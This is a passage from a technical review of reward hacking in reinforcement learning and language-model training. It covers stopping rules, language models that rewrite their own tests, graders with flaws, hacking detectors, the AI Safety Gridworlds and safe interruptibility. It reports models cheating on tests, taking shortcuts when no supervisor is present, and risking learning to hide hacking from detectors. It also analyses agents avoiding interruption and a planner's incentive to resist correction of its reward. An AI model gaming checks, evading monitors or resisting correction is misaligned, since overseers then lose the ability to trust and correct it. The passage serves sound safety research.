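These detectors measure drift, and a policy that has greatly improved also drifts, so they are better suited to choosing which policies a person should inspect than to stopping a run automatically. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) combines several specialised detectors and reports an F1 score of 80% on Atari games and simulated robots, 10 to 15 points above general anomaly detectors. However, these figures come from the method's developers.

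### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a stopping rule that requires no measurement of true return, only a limit on how wrong the proxy can be. They treat a reward function as a vector with one number for each state-action pair, so the return is the dot product of this vector and the occupancy measure $\mu$. After a projection removes differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, the angle $\theta$ between the proxy and true vectors measures how much the two rewards disagree. When $\theta = 0$, both rewards rank all policies identically.

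Suppose an update moves the occupancy measure in a direction at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy vector $R$. The true reward vector may lie up to $\theta$ further away, so true return could fall if $\varphi+\theta$ exceeds 90 degrees. That is the same as $\cos\varphi<\sin\theta$. Since proxy return grows by $\|R\|\cos\varphi$ per unit of movement, the rule is to stop before the first update for which

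$$\frac{J_R(\pi_{i+1})-J_R(\pi_i)}{\|\mu_{i+1}-\mu_i\|}<\sin\theta\,\|R\|$$

Anyone who implements the rule should follow this inequality, because the paper's pseudocode prints it the other way round.

For example, suppose an agent can do the job, idle or take a shortcut, with proxy rewards of 1, 0 and 1.2 and true rewards of 1, 0 and 0.3. The angle is 52 degrees and the threshold is 0.72. Starting from equal probabilities, a learner that takes the steepest path first reduces the probability of idling to zero, gaining 0.91 in proxy return per unit of movement. After that, it can only move probability from the job to the shortcut, which gains 0.14 per unit. This is below the threshold, so the rule stops training at a true return of 0.62. Without the rule, true return would fall to 0.3.

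The rule can't help with the original three-action example, where the exploit has a proxy reward of 2. Its two reward vectors are 120 degrees apart, and beyond 90 degrees no update is safe in the worst case. Proxy return also grows as fast per unit of movement from idling to the job as it does from the job to the exploit, so it doesn't show where the useful part of the run ends.

The designer has to supply $\theta$, perhaps by having experts score a sample of behaviour. If $\theta$ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too large, the run stops earlier than necessary. The rule also needs occupancy measures, which take a lot of computation to estimate in large environments, and the estimates are noisy. When the gain per unit of movement falls steadily during training, the rule stops training at the point with the best worst-case true return. Otherwise it may stop at a worse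 point, but still before true return can fall.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small grids, trees and random environments, using value iteration, which computes values from a known model. True return rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It guards against every true reward within the angle, so it often stops a run whose true return is still rising. The rule makes most sense where any decline would be unacceptable. An engineer who can measure true performance, even on a sample, will usually lose less by saving checkpoints and stopping when the withheld measure clearly declines. No experiment has yet shown how well the angle rule works with PPO.

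### Language models that can change their own tests

Language models often learn to program by earning reward when their code passes tests, and some can edit those tests. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a small version of this situation in which the true reward is easy to calculate. The model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It receives one file for its solution and another with the test, and can rewrite both. The proxy reward depends mainly on whether the test passes, while a separate program determines the true reward by checking the arithmetic against the original problem.

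The researchers trained eight models with GRPO and withheld the true reward from training. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the actual task. The researchers then fine-tuned the six honest models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's stronger o4-mini. About 1.2% of those solutions cheated but remained in the data because the filter kept everything that passed the test.

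After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. But several began to exploit the test within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96.3% of problems. It nearly always rewrote the test so that every answer passed. A smaller Qwen model that had learned to cheat without the examples changed the target number instead. One 8-billion-parameter Llama model did not learn to cheat. Models that had learned to cheat here also cheated on ordinary programming benchmarks.

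Khalifa and colleagues note that the same kind of tampering has occurred in production training, citing 2025 studies by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI and MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. Their own experiment shows that a hack rate near zero at the start of a run gives little protection against hacking later.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, measured how hard it is to predict when hacking will take over. They did 325 training runs with two small Qwen models on programming problems with known loopholes, and defined onset as the first step where at least half the outputs cheat. Their description of the setup doesn't name the training algorithm. A model that cheated more at the start sometimes took longer to reach onset, and repeated runs with identical settings reached it at different times.

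The onset of hacking varies enough between runs that the median onset in five real runs missed the median of five further runs by 24% on average. A step count that was safe in one run is therefore a poor rule for when to stop the next. Deng and colleagues reduced the error to 11% with a simulator fitted to ten runs of a smaller model. They also found that sampling more answers per problem made hacking start earlier, and that ordering problems from easy to hard made hacking worse. Using the simulator to choose a better order let training run almost twice as long before hacking began.

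### Language models trained on a grader

Another language model often grades open-ended answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO against a grader with a known flaw. The grader added 0.5 points whenever an answer had a particular feature, such as self-praise. They used the grader's score without this bonus as the withheld measure.

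Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of flaw and dataset. It began between steps 68 and 478, and earlier when the rewarded feature already tended to occur in good answers. For example, certain rewarded words were correlated with success from the start, so ordinary learning made them more common before the model began to exploit them.

The damage depended on the grader's flaw. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the original model scored 42.8, and training with a clean grader raised the score to 47.4. Training with a grader that rewarded self-praise lowered it to 36.1, while training with one that rewarded words of blessing produced a score of 43.2. An engineer who compared the blessing-trained model only with the original would see a small gain and miss that it scored 4.2 points below the model trained with a clean grader.

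Wang and colleagues then tested whether other language models could find the onset using only the prompts, outputs, visible scores and grading criteria. One system, RHDA, compares early outputs with late ones, identifies a candidate shortcut, counts how often it appears and narrows down when it spread. A simpler monitor examines each step separately.

| Flaw and dataset | Onset | RHDA | Monitor reading steps in isolation |
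|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 | 482 | 332 |
| Favoured words, instructions | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Format, instructions | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Favoured words, health | 91 | 86 | Missed |
| Blessings, health | 68 | 75 | Missed |
| Self-praise, health | 460 | 454 | Missed |

A single answer with a kind phrase looks harmless, and you have to compare answers over time to see that nearly all of them now have one. RHDA's estimate of step 383 for the onset of the format flaw isn't clearly wrong, because the flaw spread slowly and other reasonable thresholds would put its onset as late as step 443. RHDA also searched completed logs, which is easier than raising an alarm during a run.

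### Keeping the checks trustworthy

A withheld test is useful only if the agent can't access the answers. The coding company Cursor audited Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming problems, and found that 63% of the model's successful solutions came from looking up the existing fix. When Cursor hid the project history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor was evaluating a finished model, but the same leak would invalidate a withheld test during training.

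Published hack rates for finished models also need careful interpretation. According to *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible programming problems, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. A prompt against cheating lowered the rates to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. Because the problems have no honest solution, these rates measure how often a model cheats when that is the only way to pass. They can't be used to estimate how often it cheats on ordinary tasks or to identify which training method caused the behaviour.

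Language models can screen far more recordings than people can read, but they also raise false alarms. In *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for such detectors, Gemini wrongly flagged 2.2% of outputs without hacking, while GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35.3%. Even at Gemini's rate, if only one output in a thousand involves hacking, there would be about 22 false alarms for each real case. A rise in the share of flagged outputs is therefore more informative than any single flag, and a person should read some of the flagged outputs before anyone stops the run.

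A model's written reasoning can't establish whether it is hacking either. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes models that use a loophole while writing a plausible explanation. Their training accuracy rose sharply while test accuracy stagnated or fluctuated. Signals from inside the network may help. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* tested whether models could predict which wrong answers the tests would accept. This ability appeared before sustained hacking, and while visible cheating was still rare, it predicted how soon and how severely a model would hack.

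Adding a successful detector to the reward is risky because the model may learn to hide its hacking, a danger for which Deng and colleagues cite the OpenAI study by Baker and colleagues. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) extends the warning to detectors that only trigger early stopping. The pressure to evade detection should be much weaker there, since a penalty in the reward acts at every update and a stopping signal acts only occasionally. Still, an engineer who keeps restarting a run until it finishes without an alarm is selecting for policies that the detector misses.

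## Whether value-based and planning methods exploit flawed rewards less

Reward hacking also occurs with other methods, although most of the runs described so far used policy gradient methods. SAC lost true return in the glucose task of Pan and colleagues, and the agent that covered dirt with a rug in Osei's gridworld was a DQN.

Policy gradient, value-based and planning methods all have the same objective when given the same flawed proxy reward. If an exploit earns the highest possible proxy return, any learner that maximises that return perfectly will end up using it. The methods can still differ in which exploits they find and how soon. They also respond differently to interruptions and to changes in the reward itself, and the choice of method can matter a lot in those cases.

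### How each family reaches the exploit

In the three-action example, the job earns a proxy reward of 1 and the exploit earns 2. The policy gradient at first favours the job, which starts out ten times as likely as the exploit. At a learning rate of 0.1, true return takes about 1,000 updates to fall to zero, and for much of that time the policy does the job well.

Q-learning has no such bias towards actions that are already common. Suppose all its estimates start at zero, its step size is 0.1, and it picks a random action 10% of the time. Even if it settles on the job first, it tries the exploit about once in 30 decisions. After seven tries, its estimate for the exploit is $2(1-0.9^7)=1.04$, which is more than the job's estimate can reach, so it switches to the exploit after about 210 decisions on average.

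A planner given the rewards compares 1, 0 and 2 and picks the exploit at its first decision. It has no initial period of good behaviour, so the engineer has no earlier checkpoint to return to.

The order can change when an exploit takes several steps. If it requires ten particular moves in a row, with four options each time, random exploration completes it about once in a million attempts, and a Q-learner may never find it. A planner with an accurate model can find it by searching ten moves ahead, without acting in the real environment. A policy gradient learner's chance of finding it depends on the starting policy. A language model fine-tuned on a few examples of cheating, like those Khalifa and colleagues studied, may find the exploit quickly.

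Searching fewer steps ahead doesn't necessarily make a planner safer. In the earlier boat example, circling earned 0.3 points per step and a finishing bonus of 400 points was 300 steps away. A planner that looks 50 steps ahead, with no estimate of later rewards, counts 15 points for circling and nothing for finishing, so it circles.

### A2C and Rainbow on the same gridworlds

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) made the most direct comparison in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. They trained A2C, an on-policy actor-critic method closely related to A3C, and Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on the same small grids. The agent trains on a visible reward, while a hidden performance score measures what the designer wants. The reward and the score differ in five of the environments.

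| Environment | Intended behaviour | What the learners did |
|---|---|---|
| Absent supervisor | Always take the long way round a penalty tile | Both crossed the tile when no supervisor was present |
| Side effects | Push a box where the agent could still move it back | Both ignored whether the move was reversible |
| Boat race | Complete laps of a track | Both went back and forth instead |
| Tomato watering | Water the plants | Both used a bucket that makes every plant look watered |
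| Off switch | Ignore a button that disables interruptions | A2C pressed the button, Rainbow ignored it |

The exploits differ in how much reward they yield. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, a 2026 paper that reuses these environments, reports that the shortcut past an absent supervisor yields 47 visible points but only 17 true ones, while the long way yields 41 of each. The supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the shortcut then carries a penalty of 30 visible points. The best policy for the visible reward therefore takes the shortcut only when the supervisor is absent, and averages 44 visible and 29 true points. Compared with always taking the long way, it gains 3 visible points and loses 12 true ones.

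In the boat race, the exploit earns the same visible reward as completing laps, as Leike and colleagues note. Entering an arrow tile in the right direction adds 3 points and every step subtracts 1, so a boat that moves back and forth over one arrow earns 50 points in 100 steps. Both learners probably settled on this because it yields a net gain after only two moves, and nothing in the visible reward then favours laps.

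These results are based on a looser standard than the update-by-update definition of reward hacking. Leike and colleagues compare each policy with the best one under the hidden score, so a policy can do badly by this standard even if its true return rose throughout training.

The comparison has other limits. Each learner trained for a million steps with 20 seeds, but the published curves leave out the worst quarter of the runs, partly because A2C sometimes lost its entropy and performed badly. Both learners also needed a lot of tuning before they maximised the visible reward. A badly tuned learner may hack less because it learns less, so a fair test would compare true return at equal proxy return. The gridworld results show that a value-based learner can exploit a flawed reward, but they don't measure which family is more prone to doing so.

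Both families also learn shortcuts that don't come from a flawed reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) tested trained Atari agents on simplified versions of their games. Scores dropped for PPO and IMPALA as well as for DQN and its relatives.

### Why Q-learning can ignore interruptions

In the off-switch environment, the route to the goal crosses a tile where the agent has a 50% chance of being interrupted. An interrupted agent stays on the tile until the episode ends and loses a point at every step. Pressing a button removes this risk but makes the route longer. Pressing it maximises visible return, but the designer wants the agent neither to seek nor to avoid interruptions.

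The explanation for Rainbow's behaviour lies in the target of its update. Q-learning and a similar on-policy method called Sarsa use

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{executed}})$$

Suppose the return is 40 for moving on from the tile, −60 for being forced to stay, and 36 for taking the route with the button. Sarsa averages the two outcomes on the tile to get −10, so it learns to press the button. Q-learning uses only the best action available on the tile, as if nobody would interfere, so it values the tile at 40 and walks straight on. A2C learns from the returns it receives, including those of interrupted episodes, which creates the same incentive as in Sarsa to favour the button.

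The result depends on an implementation detail. When the interruption replaces "left" with "up", the learner has to store "up" as the action taken. If it stores "left", the bad outcome lowers the value of moving left, and the interruptions affect the policy. Leike and colleagues had to change their code to store the replacement action.

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, proved the result for Q-learning with a finite number of states. They motivate it with a robot that earns a reward of 1 for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. These shutdowns reduce the average reward for carrying to 0.5, ignoring walking time, so the robot learns to stay inside. The designer still wants it to go out, because the shutdowns are not part of the task.

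In the formal model, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy. In a state where a person wants to interrupt, this happens with probability $\theta$, which may approach 1 during training. A learner is safely interruptible if its own policy still converges to the best behaviour for a world without interruptions.

Q-learning needs to keep trying every action for this to hold. With $m$ actions, one suitable schedule on the $n$-th visit to a state is

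$$\epsilon=\frac{c}{\sqrt n},\qquad \theta=1-\frac{c'}{\sqrt n}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the chance of a random action and $c$ and $c'$ are constants between 0 and 1. The agent then tries each action with probability at least $cc'/(mn)$. The sum of $1/n$ over all visits is infinite, so the agent never stops trying any action, even though interruptions become almost certain.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that the difference depends mainly on which next action enters the target, rather than on whether learning is off-policy or on-policy, as researchers first proposed. If Sarsa samples that action from its own policy instead of using the one executed, it remains on-policy but ignores interruptions, as Q-learning does. Methods that maximise the total reward they observe, such as evolution strategies, adapt to interruptions and may learn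 to avoid them. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

An agent can also harm itself by ignoring changes to its actions. In another gridworld, a flask of whisky gives 5 points but makes the agent act at random 90% of the time, which delays it on the way to gold worth 50. Rainbow drank the whisky because it valued the state afterwards as if it could still walk straight to the gold. The same network learned to avoid the flask when trained with Sarsa's target. A learner that ignores an operator's interruptions may therefore also ignore damage to its own motors.

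Safe interruptibility is a separate problem from a flawed reward. Orseau and Armstrong assume the reward is correct and ask how to keep interruptions from distorting what the agent learns. Rainbow ignored interruptions, but it still exploited the reward in the other four environments.

### The same gridworlds with language models

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the gridworlds into text and gave them to four language models from 2025. The prompts showed the grid and the available moves but didn't mention the goal or the reward. Episodes lasted at most 50 steps. Each cell in the table below gives the visible score followed by the hidden one.

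| Model | Absent supervisor | Boat race | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 / 0.4 | −19.0 / −14.0 | 10.7 / 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 / 13.4 | 9.4 / 12.7 | 13.3 / 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.5 / 5.4 | −19.9 / −9.1 | 5.0 / 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 / 12.3 | 24.1 / 48.4 | 7.8 / 3.8 |

In the absent supervisor task, the two scores differ by 30 points each time a model crosses the tile unsupervised. A model that did so in every unsupervised episode would have an average gap of about 15. The measured gaps are 13.5 to 17.1, so all four models took the shortcut in nearly every unsupervised episode. These scores are weak evidence of reward hacking, because the models hadn't trained on this reward and, with no stated goal, a short route to the exit is a reasonable guess at the task.

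High scores can also be misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a high hidden score in the off-switch environment because it mistook the interruption tile for an item and walked onto it to collect it.

Çağatan and Zhao then used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In the absent supervisor task, the largest model reached a visible score of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. In the boat race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to move back and forth over one arrow, which gave them a visible score of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. They learned this even though the training included a small penalty on KL divergence from the reference model.

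The paper's measurements show that training greatly improved hidden performance, although its summary says training failed to improve it. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model had a hidden score of −62.5 in the absent supervisor task. Training opened a gap between the scores because the visible score rose further. The trained models still fell short of the 41 points that the longer route would have earned.

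Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to poor exploration and tried several remedies:

- Comparing individual steps, not just whole episodes, made no difference in the two environments where they tried it, one of them the absent supervisor task.
- Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut.
- A longer history of past moves in the prompt didn't help either.
- An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 left the exploits in place, and a coefficient of 0.1 made the models produce incoherent text.

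The rewards may offer a simpler explanation. Without a supervisor, the shortcut earns more visible reward than the long way, so a model that explored both routes should still choose the shortcut. Better exploration could help only in supervised episodes, where the long way earns more. In the boat race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24 visible points by completing laps, only slightly more than the 22 that the trained models earned by shuttling. A value-based learner would face the same rewards, although this study didn't include one.

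### Filtering the experience of a value-based learner

Opryshko and colleagues provide further evidence that value-based learners hack rewards. They trained DDQN, a variant of DQN, on four gridworlds and TD3 on three simulated robots. The gridworlds were absent supervisor, tomato watering, the box-moving task described earlier, and Rocks and Diamonds, in which a switch makes worthless rocks give 10 points per step.

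The robot tasks included added bonuses that simulate a faulty sensor or a way to tamper with the reward. A robot arm gets 50 points for holding its tip in a small region for 15 steps. A four-legged robot gets a bonus for hitting the ground hard while moving fast, and a running robot gets one for keeping its front end close to the ground at high speed. Both learners pursued the spurious rewards. No policy gradient method such as PPO was tested on these tasks, so the results don't show which family hacks more.

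The group's remedy, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), filters new experience before it enters the replay buffer. The learner keeps a reward model $\hat R$, which predicts the reward for each action, alongside its usual value estimates. For every new transition, MCVL follows these steps:

1. If the observed reward is close to the reward model's prediction, the transition goes straight into the buffer.
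2. Otherwise, MCVL makes two copies of the learner and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new transition and one without it.
3. It runs the two resulting policies from the same starting states and scores each run with the current reward model and value estimates:

$$\hat G=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\hat R(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n)$$

4. If the policy trained with the transition scores at least as well, MCVL stores the transition. If it scores worse, MCVL discards the transition and resets the environment.

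In the absent supervisor task, the learner first trains in a version where the supervisor is always present, so its reward model predicts a penalty for crossing the tile. When the learner later crosses the tile unsupervised and receives no penalty, the mismatch triggers a check. A copy of the learner trained on this experience crosses more often. Because the reward model still predicts the penalty, that copy scores worse, and MCVL discards the experience.

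Training both copies matters because a single update hardly changes the policy. By the time ordinary training has changed the policy noticeably, the value estimates and the reward model have already learned from the spurious reward. Discarding the suspicious transition worked better than replacing its reward with a large penalty. The stored penalties kept the copies from learning the exploit, which made later exploits harder to detect.

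#### What the filter achieved

In all seven tasks, with ten seeds each, MCVL's true return was comparable to that of a learner trained on the true reward. On the robots, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. With the standard gridworld settings, each of the two copies takes 5,000 updates and is scored over 20 runs of 30 steps, so a single check takes 10,000 updates and 1,200 simulated steps.

The method needs starting data that contains no hacking. In the box-moving task, it did no better than ordinary DDQN when it had no such data, but it avoided the exploit in every seed after 300 training steps in a safe version. For the robots, random movements provided enough data because they hardly ever trigger the bonuses. But for the gridworlds, the researchers had to build versions with the exploit removed, which requires knowing about the exploit in advance.

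These data may have contributed more than the filter. Opryshko and colleagues also trained a learner without the filter, using the predictions of a reward model frozen after the initial training. It matched the learner trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The filter clearly helped in the absent supervisor task, where nine of the ten unfiltered runs did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward. In tomato watering, MCVL worked only when it scored the copies with an environment model that included which plants were really wet.

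There is also a theoretical guarantee. If the scores are within $\epsilon$ of true return for both copies, an accepted transition can make the resulting policy at most $2\epsilon$ worse than it would have been without it. With an accurate model of the environment and enough scoring runs,

$$\epsilon\le\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_R+\gamma^n\epsilon_Q$$

where $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_Q$ are the largest errors of the reward model and the value estimates, measured against the true reward. For $\gamma=0.95$ and $n=30$, the factor on $\epsilon_R$ is 15.7. If the reward model wrongly credits a single exploit with 5 points, the guarantee allows a loss of about 157 points, which makes it useless in exactly the cases where someone needs it.

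Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that MCVL would not have stopped the CoastRunners boat from circling to hit targets. Ordinary driving also earns points for hitting targets, so the reward model would learn to give reward for them, and circling to hit more would score well. The filter is better suited to rewards that suddenly stop matching past experience than to a reward that was wrong from the start.

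The group also tested whether a penalty on visited states could have had the same effect. For each gridworld and seed, they looked for a penalty weight that would rank the policy trained on the true reward above both the cautious starting policy and the hacking one. In Rocks and Diamonds, no seed had such a weight. In the absent supervisor task, 40% to 100% of seeds did, depending on how the researchers turned the value estimates into a policy and measured divergence. They only compared three finished policies, so the test doesn't show what training with the penalty would produce.

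### How search exploits errors in a learned model

None of these gridworld and robot studies included a planner. The closest comparison is by Gao and colleagues, who found that the gold reward rose and then fell with both PPO and best-of-$n$ sampling, a very simple kind of search. Karwowski and colleagues saw the same pattern in some of their experiments with value iteration. The problem can therefore occur without gradient estimates.

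A planner with a learned model also favours plans whose return the model overestimates, because it selects the plan with the highest predicted return. Searching more can make this worse.

Suppose a planner knows several familiar plans worth 10 points each, and the model predicts their returns correctly. Other plans are unusual and worth nothing, and the model's errors on them are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. If the planner considers 10 unusual plans, the highest predicted return among them averages about 7.7, and the planner usually chooses a familiar plan. If it considers 1,000, the highest predicted return averages about 16, and the planner chooses a worthless plan.

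Exploiting a learned model's errors differs from reward hacking if only the predictions of future states are wrong, because the plan also earns less proxy reward than the model predicted. An engineer can detect the problem by comparing predicted and received returns. The distinction disappears when the reward also comes from a learned model and nobody measures anything else. Opryshko and colleagues saw this in one run of the four-legged robot with a frozen reward model, where the predicted return rose far above what the robot could earn while its true return collapsed. The learner was TD3, so a value-based method can exploit a learned reward model without planning.

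### Why a planner can lack a reason to tamper

Planning also has a possible advantage when an agent can change its own reward. At time $t$, a planner can value a future by the rewards it expects to receive, or by its present reward function:

$$\sum_k\gamma^k R_{t+k}(s_{t+k})\qquad\text{or}\qquad\sum_k\gamma^k R_t(s_{t+k})$$

In the first sum, $R_{t+k}$ is whatever reward function is in use at time $t+k$. The second sum applies the current function $R_t$ to every future state.

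Rocks and Diamonds, an example from a 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues on reward tampering, shows the difference. A diamond in the goal area adds 1 point per step and a rock subtracts 1, but flipping a switch makes the rock add 10. The table compares two plans over 20 steps, ignoring the time needed to push the objects into place.

| Plan | Rewards the agent will receive | Value under the present reward function |
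|---|---|---|
| Move a diamond to the goal | 20 | 20 |
| Flip the switch, then move a rock to the goal | 200 | −20 |

A planner that maximises received rewards flips the switch, but one that judges plans by its present reward function gains nothing by flipping it. Opryshko and colleagues credit Everitt and colleagues with working out conditions under which this approach removes the incentive to tamper. MCVL applies a similar idea to value-based learning by scoring possible future policies with the learner's current estimates. The advantage therefore comes from how an agent evaluates the future, and methods other than planning can share it.

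This protects the reward function from tampering but doesn't correct it. In the three-action example, the current reward function already gives the exploit 2 points, so the planner still picks it.

Evaluating plans with the present reward function also doesn't stop an agent from manipulating its own observations. If the tomato planner applies that function to predicted observations, the bucket still looks like the best plan because every plant will look wet. To avoid this, the planner has to predict which plants will actually be wet and apply the reward function to that prediction.

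A planner that relies on its present reward function might resist a correction. Suppose the designer is about to reduce the exploit's reward from 2 to 0. If the planner predicts that it will then switch to the job, that future is worth 1 point per step under the present function instead of 2, so the planner has an incentive to prevent the correction if it can. It lacks this incentive if it assumes that its later actions will still follow the present function, much as Q-learning values a tile as if nobody will interrupt the agent there.
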